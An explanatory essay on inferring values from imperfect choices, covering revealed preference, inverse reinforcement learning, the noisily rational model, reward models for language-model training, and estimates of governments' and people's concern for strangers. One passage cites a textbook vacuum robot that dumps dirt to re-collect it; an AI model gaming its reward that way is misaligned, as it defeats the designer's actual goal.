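# Inferring values from imperfect behaviour, and what aid and food spending show about governments' concern for people abroad

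## What does it mean to infer values from behaviour?

Inferring values from behaviour means working backwards from what someone does to what they care about. A commuter who pays a two-dollar toll every morning to save ten minutes probably values those ten minutes at two dollars or more. Economists reason this way to estimate what a shorter journey or cleaner air is worth to people, and AI researchers do it to teach a machine a task from the behaviour of people who are good at it. This reasoning always depends on an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they take better options more often than worse ones, but not every time.

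A government's values are hard to infer from its pledges or its spending. The member states of the United Nations have pledged to end hunger everywhere, but most of the rich ones give well under one percent of national income in aid. The pledge suggests that these governments care about hungry people abroad and the low spending suggests that they care very little, but either inference may be wrong. A government could care a good deal but doubt that aid works, or care hardly at all and give for reasons of trade and diplomacy. Interpreting the spending requires first saying what a "value" is and what it takes to infer one from a decision.

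### Preferences, utility and reward

A preference is a person's or group's ranking of one option above another. Economists often attach numbers to such rankings and call the numbers utilities. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Hausman (2023) illustrates this by listing a person's options on lined paper, with better options on higher lines and ties on the same line, then numbering the lines so that higher lines get higher numbers. Any numbers that preserve the order will do, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 50, 900. Utility in this sense is an option's place in the ranking, not pleasure, so it isn't the reason someone chooses a banana over an apple. Options can be ranked this way only if the person can compare any two of them and the comparisons do not run in a circle.

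A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another, so economists look at choices between gambles. Someone who is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C values B halfway between the other two. If a person's choices among gambles are consistent enough, the resulting utilities work like a temperature scale, where the zero and unit are arbitrary but differences can be meaningfully compared.

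AI researchers usually speak of a reward function instead, a rule that gives a number to each outcome and so represents what an agent values. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Rewards arrive step by step, so a course of action is worth the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

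where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In chess the function can be very short: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for everything else. A clever sacrifice earns no reward when the player makes it, and has value only because of where it leads.

It is easy to confuse reward with value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A careless observer might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she wants to avoid the flu and thinks the shot will help. Similarly, a government might pay for famine relief because it values the lives at stake or because it wants to avoid trouble at its border.

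A stated preference is inferred from what someone says, in a survey, a pledge or a declaration, while a revealed preference is inferred from what someone does. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) note in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that both can mislead, because people often do not say what they really want and often do not act rationally on it either. Netflix began with stated preferences, asking customers to rate DVDs, and later based its recommendations on what they actually watched. The change was better for its business, but not necessarily for its customers. The two kinds of evidence also overlap, because saying something is itself a kind of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes between treating a survey answer as one more piece of behaviour to explain and treating it as a report from someone with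 privileged access to their own mind.

### Samuelson's shoppers

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference to economics in 1938. Economists had grown suspicious of inner states that nobody could observe, and Samuelson proposed to rebuild consumer theory from purchases alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought, or at least likes it no less.

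The scheme works only if shoppers are consistent. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a shopper who has revealed a preference for basket x over basket y never reveals the opposite. Suppose two shoppers, Ana and Carl, each spend $9 a week on bread and apples. In week one a loaf costs $1 and an apple $2. In week two the prices swap.

| | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
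|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 loaves, 2 apples | 3 loaves, 3 apples | $9 | $12 |
| Carl | 1 loaf, 4 apples | 4 loaves, 1 apple | $6 | $6 |

In week one, Ana had just enough money for the basket she bought in week two, but she chose a different one. By week two, her first basket would have cost $12, which was more than she could spend, so she had to buy something else. Both purchases fit a single ranking that puts the first basket above the second. No ranking fits Carl's purchases, because each week he turned down the other week's basket even though it would have left him $3 in change, and a ranking can't put each basket above the other. He can't be indifferent between them either, since he could have bought the other basket and added more food to it.

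Later economists extended the test to longer records. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out circles of any length, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat adapted the test to the data researchers actually have, a finite list of purchases and the prices at the time. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives his condition as follows. Write pᵗ for the prices on occasion t and xᵗ for the basket the shopper bought. The shopper directly reveals a preference for xᵗ over x if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·x, that is, if x cost no more than xᵗ at those prices. If a chain of such comparisons leads from xᵗ to xˢ, then xᵗ must not have been strictly cheaper than xˢ when the shopper bought xˢ. When a record meets this condition, called the generalised axiom, some utility function can explain every purchase as the best the shopper could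 afford. No such function fits a record that breaks the axiom, provided that more of something is always better.

Passing the test shows only that some ranking fits the choices, not what the shopper was after or whether her choices did her any good. Failing it doesn't always mean the shopper was confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house when the choice is between tea and going home, but goes home when the friend offers tea or cocaine. This looks inconsistent, because adding an option the visitor doesn't want shouldn't change the choice between the other two. But the visitor learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine, and the observer's mistake was to treat "tea" as the same option both times. A government that pays for a clinic abroad one year and turns down an identical one the next may likewise have learned something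 about the people running it.

### Machines that learn by watching

Sixty years after Samuelson, computer scientists came to the same problem for a different reason. A reinforcement-learning program needs a reward function before it can learn anything, and outside games these are surprisingly hard to write. In a well-known textbook example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, and the robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. A reward function for driving is even harder to write. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but would then have to account for its distance from the cars in front and behind, and adjust the balance by trial and error. Most drivers manage the merge without being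 able to state the trade-offs they are making.

Another option is to have the machine work out the reward function from the drivers' behaviour. Russell (1998) proposed this in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, also as a way to model human and animal behaviour, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave procedures for doing it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The method is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from rewards and looks for good behaviour. The inverse method starts from behaviour, usually a record of situations and the actions someone took in them, and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Abbeel and Ng then used the idea in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to have a program learn a task from an expert's demonstration.

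A program could also copy what the expert does without any theory of what the expert wants. The advantage of inferring the reward function is that it applies better to new situations. If the road changes a little, a memorised set of actions may be useless, but the driver still wants to arrive quickly and safely. Similarly, an observer who has only a government's last budget can predict a similar one for next year, but an observer who knew what the government valued could say something about what it would do if its revenue doubled or if aid became twice as effective.

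Economists had wanted that kind of prediction all along. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how a branch of econometrics and this branch of machine learning separately arrived at much the same mathematics. Their economic example is Denmark, where new cars have been taxed so heavily for so long that past data offer little guide to what a lower tax would do. Researchers therefore used car purchases and sales under the high tax to estimate what Danish owners want, then used those estimates to simulate lower taxes. The main difference from Samuelson's shoppers is that the choices come in sequences. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that work on eliciting preferences has mostly dealt with single decisions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with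 many steps, each changing the situation for the next.

### Choices, beliefs and a model of the chooser

Samuelson hoped to infer preferences from choices alone, but Hausman uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to show that this is impossible. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, but she is only drugged, so he could still have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. A defender of Samuelson can reply that economists use "preference" in a technical sense, but Hausman answers that they don't do so consistently. When they explain why investors bought shares in private prisons after Donald Trump's election in 2016, they appeal to the investors' expectations as well as their liking for money.

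De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who knows that he hates anchovies will suspect a mistake, but must have learned of his dislike from something other than this choice.

Even once the beliefs are settled, the observer needs a behavioural model, an account of how values and beliefs lead to action. Suppose a chess player sees that her opponent can take her queen and leaves it there anyway. If the observer's model assumes that players always make the best move for their purposes, he will conclude that she wanted to lose the queen, perhaps as a sacrifice or to let a child win. If it allows for blunders, he will conclude that she probably wanted to win and played badly. Skalse and Abate note that most methods in the field use one of a few simple models, all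 of which treat the chooser as perfect or nearly so. In one of these, the noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value, so the chooser is more likely to pick better options but sometimes makes mistakes.

Every inference from behaviour to values combines observed choices, the beliefs the observer attributes to the chooser, and a model linking values to choices. In daily life, people supply the beliefs and the model so readily that they hardly notice. Gorman and Armstrong call some of these extra premises "normative assumptions". One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that anger at you is not a good thing. A machine starts without such premises, so somebody has to supply them.

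A government's observed choices are the lines in its budget. The relevant beliefs are what ministers and legislators expect a dollar of aid to do, including how much of it they think will reach poor people. The model has to describe how cabinets, parliaments and lobbies together settle on an amount, which is much harder than modelling a shopper's choices. Philosophers also disagree about whether a government has values at all. Those who take preferences to be states of mind deny that institutions have them, though they allow that an institution's behaviour can show a pattern of choice. Functionalists identify preferences by the part they play in producing behaviour, so they hold that a government can have preferences if the best explanation of its conduct needs them. Interpreting a budget requires only the weaker claim that a government's "values" are the priorities that best account for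 what it does, whether or not any single official holds them.

### How much one person counts for another

The relevant priority in foreign aid is a welfare weight, w, which is how much the decision-maker values a gain in one person's welfare relative to the same gain for a reference person, here usually a fellow citizen. A weight of 1 means the two gains count equally, and a weight of 0 means the first person's welfare does not count at all.

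Suppose an official can spend $100 on Karin, a fellow citizen, or on Amina, who lives in a poorer country. The money would raise Karin's welfare by 1 unit and Amina's by 5, because Amina has much less to begin with. If w is the weight the official gives Amina's welfare relative to Karin's, helping Karin scores 1 and helping Amina scores 5w. Assuming the official always takes the option with the higher score, w is at most 1/5 if the official helps Karin and at least 1/5 if the official helps Amina. An official who helps Amina could therefore still count her welfare at only a quarter of Karin's.

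What we can infer about w depends on what the official believes. An official who expects half the money to go missing expects Amina to gain about 2.5 units, so helping Karin now shows only that w is no more than 0.4. If the official expects just a fifth to arrive, the two expected gains are equal, and someone who cares about both women equally could help either. The inference also depends on how we model the official's choices. An official who sometimes makes mistakes might help Karin at any value of w, so a single decision to help her makes low values more likely but doesn't rule out high ones.

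The threshold also depends on the units used to measure welfare. Utilities inferred from a person's choices have an arbitrary unit, so Karin's and Amina's choices don't determine how a unit for one compares with a unit for the other. If the observer had measured Amina's welfare in units half the size, her gain would have been 10 and the threshold 1/10, even though the official and the decision were the same. Anyone who puts a number on w has already chosen a way to compare gains between people, such as by income or by years of healthy life.

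## How does the noisily rational model turn choices into values?

Suppose the official choosing between Karin and Amina counts Amina's welfare at half of Karin's, so that w = 0.5. Helping Amina then scores 2.5 and helping Karin scores 1, so Amina is always the better choice. The official makes ten such decisions, helping Amina in the first nine but misreading a file and helping Karin in the tenth. An observer who assumes perfect choice will conclude from the first nine decisions that w is at least 0.2, and from the tenth that it is at most 0.2. Only w = 0.2 fits all ten, so the observer rules out the true value because of one mistake, and would still rule it out after another hundred correct decisions.

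Early inverse reinforcement learning procedures, such as those in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, which real behaviour seldom is. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when people act imperfectly, there is often no reward function that makes what they did both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, but doesn't explain the behaviour. The observer needs a model in which people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones.

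### The formula

The noisily rational model gives each option a probability that depends on its value:

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(a′))

Here V(a) is the value of option a to the chooser, and the sum runs over all the available options. The exponential function, exp, gives a positive number even when the value is negative, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value.

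With only two options, a and b, the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β(V(a) − V(b))

Only the difference in value between the options matters. If β is 1, the chooser picks a about 73% of the time when a is better by 1 unit, and 95% of the time when it is better by 3 units.

When β is 0, every exponential equals 1 and the chooser picks at random, whatever the options are worth. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Bierlaire derives both limits in *Note on the scale parameter* and adds that options tied for best share the probability equally. At the upper limit the chooser is perfect again, so the official's slip is as damaging as before. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show that as the assumed β goes to infinity, the probability of a reward function falls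 to zero if the person has even once chosen an option that doesn't maximise it.

### Where the formula comes from

The idea that choice is partly random came from the laboratory, where an experimenter can state every payoff and probability. Outside the laboratory, an observer can rarely be sure how someone understands their options. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people gambles with stated terms. Their subjects did not always respond to the same gamble in the same way, but the probability of accepting a gamble changed systematically with its terms.

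In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a general rule in which each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Setting an option's strength to exp(βV) gives the formula above. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, which leads to wrong predictions when options resemble each other. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take red buses, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. An observer who counts red and blue buses as separate options, each equal in value to driving, will expect only a third of commuters to drive. Similarly, an observer who lists one programme at home and five near-identical ones abroad will expect a ministry with no preference to choose one abroad five times in six. If the ministry splits its choices evenly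 between home and abroad, the observer will infer that it strongly favours home.

The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula from a different starting point. He recounts in ACCESS Magazine that he wanted a practical way to predict choices between separate alternatives when people's tastes differ, and that he drew on the work of Luce and other psychologists. In this approach, called random utility, an option's total value is V plus a part that the researcher cannot see. People always choose the option with the highest total, but their choices look random to someone who sees only V. If the unseen parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. A small β then means that the unseen parts are large.

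In McFadden's version, the chooser doesn't have to make mistakes. A low β may mean that the chooser is careless, or that the researcher has missed much of what the chooser cares about. For example, a ministry that seems erratic about foreign projects might be responding consistently to corruption reports that the researcher has never read.

McFadden (1976) also applied this kind of analysis to a government body. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, he studied how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes, and inferred from the outcomes a rule that the agency behaved as if it were following. Such a rule fits the weak sense in which a government has values. Economists have since fitted the exploded logit, a version of the model for ranked lists, to a welfare programme.

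A government's best choice can also depend on what other governments do. If it expects its neighbours to pay for famine relief, it may see less reason to contribute. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended noisy choice to such situations in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Each player in their model chooses better strategies more often and assumes that the others do the same. As the errors shrink, the predictions approach some of the game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player could do better by changing only their own. The model fits many experiments, but this may be weak evidence for it. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the errors, the model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any such game.

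*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers another justification for the model. Suppose an observer knows only that someone's choices fall short of the best available by no more than a certain amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this, the noisily rational one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out. It therefore adds no assumption about which mistakes the person makes. β is lower when the average shortfall is larger.

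### Working backwards from ten decisions

The formula goes from values to choices, and Bayes' rule reverses it. The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate value before seeing any choices. The formula then gives the likelihood, which is how probable the observed choices would be if that candidate were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate in light of the evidence:

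P(w | choices) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w)

Suppose the observer of the official's ten decisions starts with four candidate weights and considers them equally likely. With β = 1 and a weight of w, the chance of helping Amina in a single decision is 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 5w)). The official helped Amina nine times and Karin once, so the likelihood of the whole record is the ninth power of that chance, multiplied by the chance of helping Karin.

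| Candidate weight w | Chance of helping Amina in one decision | Likelihood of all ten decisions | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.000005 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.0010 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.0298 | 65% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.0153 | 33% |

The true weight of 0.5 is now the most probable, and 0.2, the weight the observer had to infer when assuming perfect choice, is now very improbable. An official with a weight of 1 would have helped Amina nearly every time, so the one decision in Karin's favour makes that weight much less probable but doesn't rule it out. If the observer considered every possible weight instead of four, the likelihood would peak at about 0.64. This is slightly above the true weight because the official happened to make fewer mistakes than someone with β = 1 and w = 0.5 usually would.

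All these numbers depend on β. Ghosal and colleagues note that many researchers leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or pick another fixed value by rule of thumb. To test whether this matters, they simulated people giving feedback to a robot in small grid worlds. They first had each simulated person respond to four known reward functions, five times each, and found the β that best fitted the responses. The robot then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. It did about as well as a robot that had the true β. When the simulated person was very erratic, it did far better than a robot that assumed β was 1.

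Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. An observer who overestimates β treats each choice as near proof, so a few mistakes produce a confident wrong answer, whereas one who underestimates it mostly stays unsure. But they used only five responses at a time. With a long record, a β that is too low can distort the estimate badly, as the ministry example below shows.

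An observer can't assign a cabinet a known set of values and count how often it errs. The nearest equivalent might be to watch it choose between two projects at home, where concern for foreigners plays no part. This would work only if the cabinet is as careful, and the observer as well informed, about projects abroad as about those at home.

### From single choices to sequences

A government may pay for a road this year only so that it can supply a clinic next year. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) handles such cases by replacing an action's immediate reward in the formula with Q*(s, a), the total reward that someone in situation s can expect from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where α is the paper's name for β, and multiplying these probabilities across steps gives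 the likelihood of the whole record. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is pursuing reward, not experimenting, and that their way of choosing stays the same over time, though for a government an election could easily change it.

Ramachandran and Amir give a simple example of why the answer should be a probability distribution over reward functions. An agent keeps returning to a state from which chance sends it to one of three places. The reward might be in any of the three, and the agent's behaviour doesn't show which. The observer's choice of prior can help. If most places probably carry no reward, the observer can choose a prior concentrated near zero. If the agent seems to be heading for a goal, a prior with most rewards very low and a few very high makes more sense.

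There are far too many reward functions to put in a table like the one above. Ramachandran and Amir's program instead moves at random from one reward function to a similar one, spending more time where the posterior is higher. The functions it visits serve as a sample from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that were good but not perfect. Some had stopped learning before they found the best strategy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's estimates were considerably closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier procedure.

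Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential formula to whole paths instead of single steps. They describe a route by its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. The probability of a route is

P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where f is the list of feature counts, θ the list of weights that the driver puts on them, and Z the sum of the exponentials over all routes. This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Of all the ways to spread probability over routes that match the drivers' average feature counts, it selects the most even one. The fitting is intuitive. If real drivers cover more interstate miles than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on interstate miles and tries again, until the averages agree.

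The two methods can give different probabilities for the same trip. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a road until a later junction. The step-by-step model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, because the first junction has two equally good turns. The path model gives each route a third. In the step-by-step model, a driver who takes all three equally often would seem to dislike the first route.

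Ziebart and colleagues tried both models on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven over 12 weeks and a road map with over 300,000 segments. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips, then compared predicted with actual routes on the other 7,403. On average, the path model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 72.4% for assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The path model was therefore only slightly better, and speed alone explained most of what the drivers did.

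### A ministry with two programmes

Imagine a ministry that repeatedly chooses between a programme at home and one abroad. The home programme produces 10 units of welfare for fellow citizens. The one abroad produces 40 units for foreigners, so it is worth 40w to the ministry. The ministry picks the programme abroad 20% of the time. The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.2 / 0.8), is −1.386, so

β(40w − 10) = −1.386

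This equation has two unknowns, β and w. If β = 1, then w = 0.215, and the ministry counts a foreigner's welfare at about a fifth of a citizen's. If β = 0.1, then w = −0.10, as though the ministry would pay to make foreigners worse off. With β that low, the ministry would choose so erratically that it would pick the programme abroad 27% of the time even if it cared nothing for foreigners (w = 0). It picks that programme only 20% of the time, so w must be negative.

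Watching the same choice for longer makes the 20% more precise but doesn't determine w, because every β still has a matching w, from below zero up to nearly 0.25.

Now suppose the ministry also faces a second choice, in which the programme abroad would produce 60 units and the one at home still produces 10, and it splits its decisions evenly. The two options then have equal value, whatever β is, so 60w = 10 and w = 0.167. With that weight, the programme abroad in the first choice is worth 6.67, which is 3.33 less than the one at home, so β = 1.386 / 3.33 = 0.42. The ministry has some concern for foreigners, and its choices are fairly noisy but show no sign of ill will.

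Because the stakes differ, the two choices together make it possible to estimate concern and noise separately. The weight w determines how large the benefit abroad must be before the ministry is as likely to choose the option abroad as the one at home, and β determines how sharply that likelihood changes around that point. Machine-learning researchers use the same principle when they watch someone act in several environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines the evidence by multiplying the likelihoods from each environment, which works because the person's reward function is the same in all of them.

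Real records are shorter than this example implies. If the ministry had made only ten decisions of the second kind, it might easily have chosen the option abroad three or seven times instead of five. The same calculation would then have given w = 0.11 or w = 0.19.

Testing the model also takes a third choice, since some pair of w and β will fit almost any two percentages. With w = 0.167 and β = 0.42, the ministry should pick a programme abroad about 80% of the time if that programme produces 80 units. If the ministry picks it only 55% of the time, no single pair of w and β can fit all three percentages.

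One reason might be that the noise changes with the stakes. Only differences in value matter in the formula, so it predicts that if both programmes in the first choice were ten times larger, the ministry would pick the one abroad about once in a million decisions, which is hard to believe. Woodford describes experiments by Khaw and colleagues in which people chose between a certain sum and a gamble. Their choices depended on the ratio of the two amounts, so multiplying both by ten made little difference. Woodford explains this by proposing that people perceive the amounts themselves imprecisely, before they compare any values. In other experiments, people made more errors when the amounts came from a wider range. An observer who varies the stakes to measure β may therefore be changing it.

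Or there may be no noise at all. Perhaps one minister in five always picks the foreign option in the first choice and the other four never do. The formula would then describe the ministry reasonably well over many years, but 0.167 would not be the weight that any of these ministers gives to foreigners.

β also depends on the unit in which we measure value. Bierlaire shows that choices determine only the product of β and the values, so researchers usually set β to 1 and scale the values to match. In the ministry example, the assumption that the home programme is worth 10 fixes the unit. If we measured all welfare in units ten times as large, the programmes would be worth 1, 4w and 6w. The weight would still be 0.167, but β would be 4.2. We therefore can't interpret a β of 1 without knowing the unit. Ziebart and colleagues solved this problem by expressing the taxi drivers' preferences in seconds,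 using a mile of interstate at 65 miles an hour as the reference. They found that drivers treated each extra road segment on a route as equivalent to 1.4 extra seconds.

### Corrections and statements as choices

The official and the ministry chose between clear alternatives, but people also reveal what they want by interrupting, complaining or giving instructions. Jeon and colleagues argue that the same formula can cover much of this behaviour, an idea they call reward-rational choice. To use it, the observer has to say what else the person could have done and what outcome each option stands for.

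Suppose someone switches a robot off as it approaches a vase, when they could have done nothing. The robot can treat switching it off as choosing for it to stop where it is, and doing nothing as choosing for it to carry on. It can then infer that stopping is probably better, as if the person had compared the two outcomes directly. Similarly, someone who pushes a robot's arm aside chose that push over pushing harder or in another direction. Even an untouched carpet can be evidence of what people want, since those who walk around it have presumably chosen to.

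Statements work the same way. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still all day. But the speaker would probably have said so if they had wanted that, so a robot that considers what else they might have said will keep moving and avoid the water. A government's pledge to end hunger is also a choice among possible pledges, including vaguer ones and none. What it reveals depends on what the government expected each option to lead to. If every pledge would lead to the same budget, the choice of words reveals very little about how much the government cares.

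When several kinds of evidence are available, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods and give each kind its own β. Saying which of two routes is better is usually easier than driving the best one, so β might need to be higher for comparisons than for demonstrations. In their experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. Ghosal and colleagues found, however, that comparisons can be more informative from the start when people are very erratic.

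The approach works less well when people's choices depart from what they want in a regular direction rather than at random. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) examines one such case, people who give in to temptation. It also considers people who choose their actions to teach the robot. Even then, a robot that assumes the person is simply choosing good options is less likely to go badly wrong than one that assumes it is being taught.

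### How comparisons train language models

The two-option version of the formula is also known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It is now a standard part of training language models such as the ones behind chatbots. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give each reply a score r such that

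P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A reply that scores 1 point more than another should win about 73% of the time, the same as an option that was better by 1 unit when β was 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The equation doesn't need a separate β because, as in Bierlaire's note, it is already included in the scale of the scores. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability that either reply wins, so comparisons show which reply is better and by how much, but not whether either is good.

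The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores, often using a reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It bases a reply's score on how much more likely the reply has become since training began, puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons.

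Both methods usually attribute a single set of values to the raters as a group. If 60% of them prefer a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one, the formula gives the blunt reply a slightly higher score. It would give the same scores if every rater slightly preferred the blunt reply but chose it only 60% of the time. The divided ministry raised the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Both methods were in use in 2025. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained open language models in eight ways, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of comparisons and the two methods. One set of comparisons was synthetic, so the choices used to represent human preferences need not come from people. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check, which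 requires no model of how people choose.

Murthy and colleagues then used noisily rational choice in reverse, to infer what the language models themselves seemed to value. They described a cake, gave a speaker's honest rating of it from one to five stars, and asked each model what the speaker would say to the baker. The eight possible answers were four descriptions and their negations. People in an earlier study who wanted to be both honest and kind tended to call a one-star cake something like "not amazing". The researchers used each model's answers to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, to being kind and to appearing to balance the two, along with a noise parameter corresponding to β.

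They also applied this test to commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative than on being kind. When told to favour one or the other, the models shifted in the expected direction, but further than people given the same goals. In the open models, the weights changed most in the first quarter of training on comparisons. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the comparisons or training method did.

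## How well does the method measure people's concern for others?

Researchers can't directly observe how much a person cares about strangers, so they can't check their estimates against the true value. But in the laboratory they can control much of what is uncertain elsewhere. The simplest way is the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The researcher sets the options and their costs, the chooser knows exactly what the stranger will receive, and the stranger can't retaliate or return the favour.

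In these experiments, the welfare weight w compares the stranger with the chooser, not with a fellow citizen. It applies to money because nobody measures welfare directly, so a w of 1/3 means the chooser would pay up to 33 cents to give the stranger a dollar.

### Is giving consistent?

If people have a stable concern for others, their gifts should fit a single ranking, as Ana's purchases did and Carl's did not. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this on 176 students from economics courses. GARP stands for the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the consistency condition for shoppers.

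Each student divided tokens with another student eight or eleven times, on different terms. In one decision, a token was worth three points to the student who held it and one point to the other, so giving a point cost three. In another, the values were reversed, so giving a point cost a third of a point. Each point was worth ten cents, and the researchers picked one decision at random to pay out. These terms work like prices, so the test for shoppers applies directly to gifts.

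Eighteen students broke the axioms, but for fourteen of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the problem. Only three had serious violations. The test was hard to pass by luck. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78% failed with eight decisions and 95% failed with eleven. The students also gave more when they had to give up less. They passed on an average of 8 tokens out of 40 when giving the other student one point meant giving up three of their own, and 12.8 tokens when it meant giving up a third of a point. The recipient's average therefore rose from 8 points to 38.

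The students were consistent in different ways. About 23% kept everything every time, 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The rest came close to one of these patterns. Someone who keeps everything has a w of 0 and someone who maximises the total has a w of 1, but no single weight fits a person who wants equal payoffs, because that person values the stranger's next dollar highly when the stranger has less and not at all when the stranger has more. Some students seemed to put a negative value on the other's gain. In an extra task, 34 students could lower the value of every token, which cut both payoffs. Eight did so at least once, mostly when the other student would receive far more than they did.

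Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, repeated the test with a graphical version of the game that collects much more data on each person. In an earlier version of the paper, Kariv and Markovits (2005) reported that ordinary demand theory explained the choices very well, and that preferences again ranged from maximising the total to pure selfishness. The 2007 experiments included a three-person game to study how people trade off the payoffs of two others. That trade-off is closer to the official's choice between Karin and Amina, where the official's own money is not at stake.

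### Putting a number on altruism

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated altruism with the noisily rational formula. They gave students in Zurich 39 dictator games with two options each, and repeated them three months later. In their model, the value of an option is

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × other's payoff

where k can take one value when the chooser is ahead of the other person and another when the chooser is behind. The most that the chooser would pay to give the other person a dollar is k / (1 − k), which is w. On average, k was about 0.25 for students who were ahead and 0.095 for those who were behind, so w was about 0.33 and 0.105. Neither value of k changed significantly over the three months.

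These averages describe a typical student who never wants to hurt anyone. Yet in some games up to a fifth of the students paid to reduce the other person's payoff. In a model with the same weights for every student, those choices can only be mistakes. Bruhin and colleagues therefore used the data to sort the students into types, each with its own weights and level of noise.

| Type | Share of students | Would pay to give the other $1 when ahead | When behind |
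|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Nothing significant | Would pay 78 cents to take $1 away |

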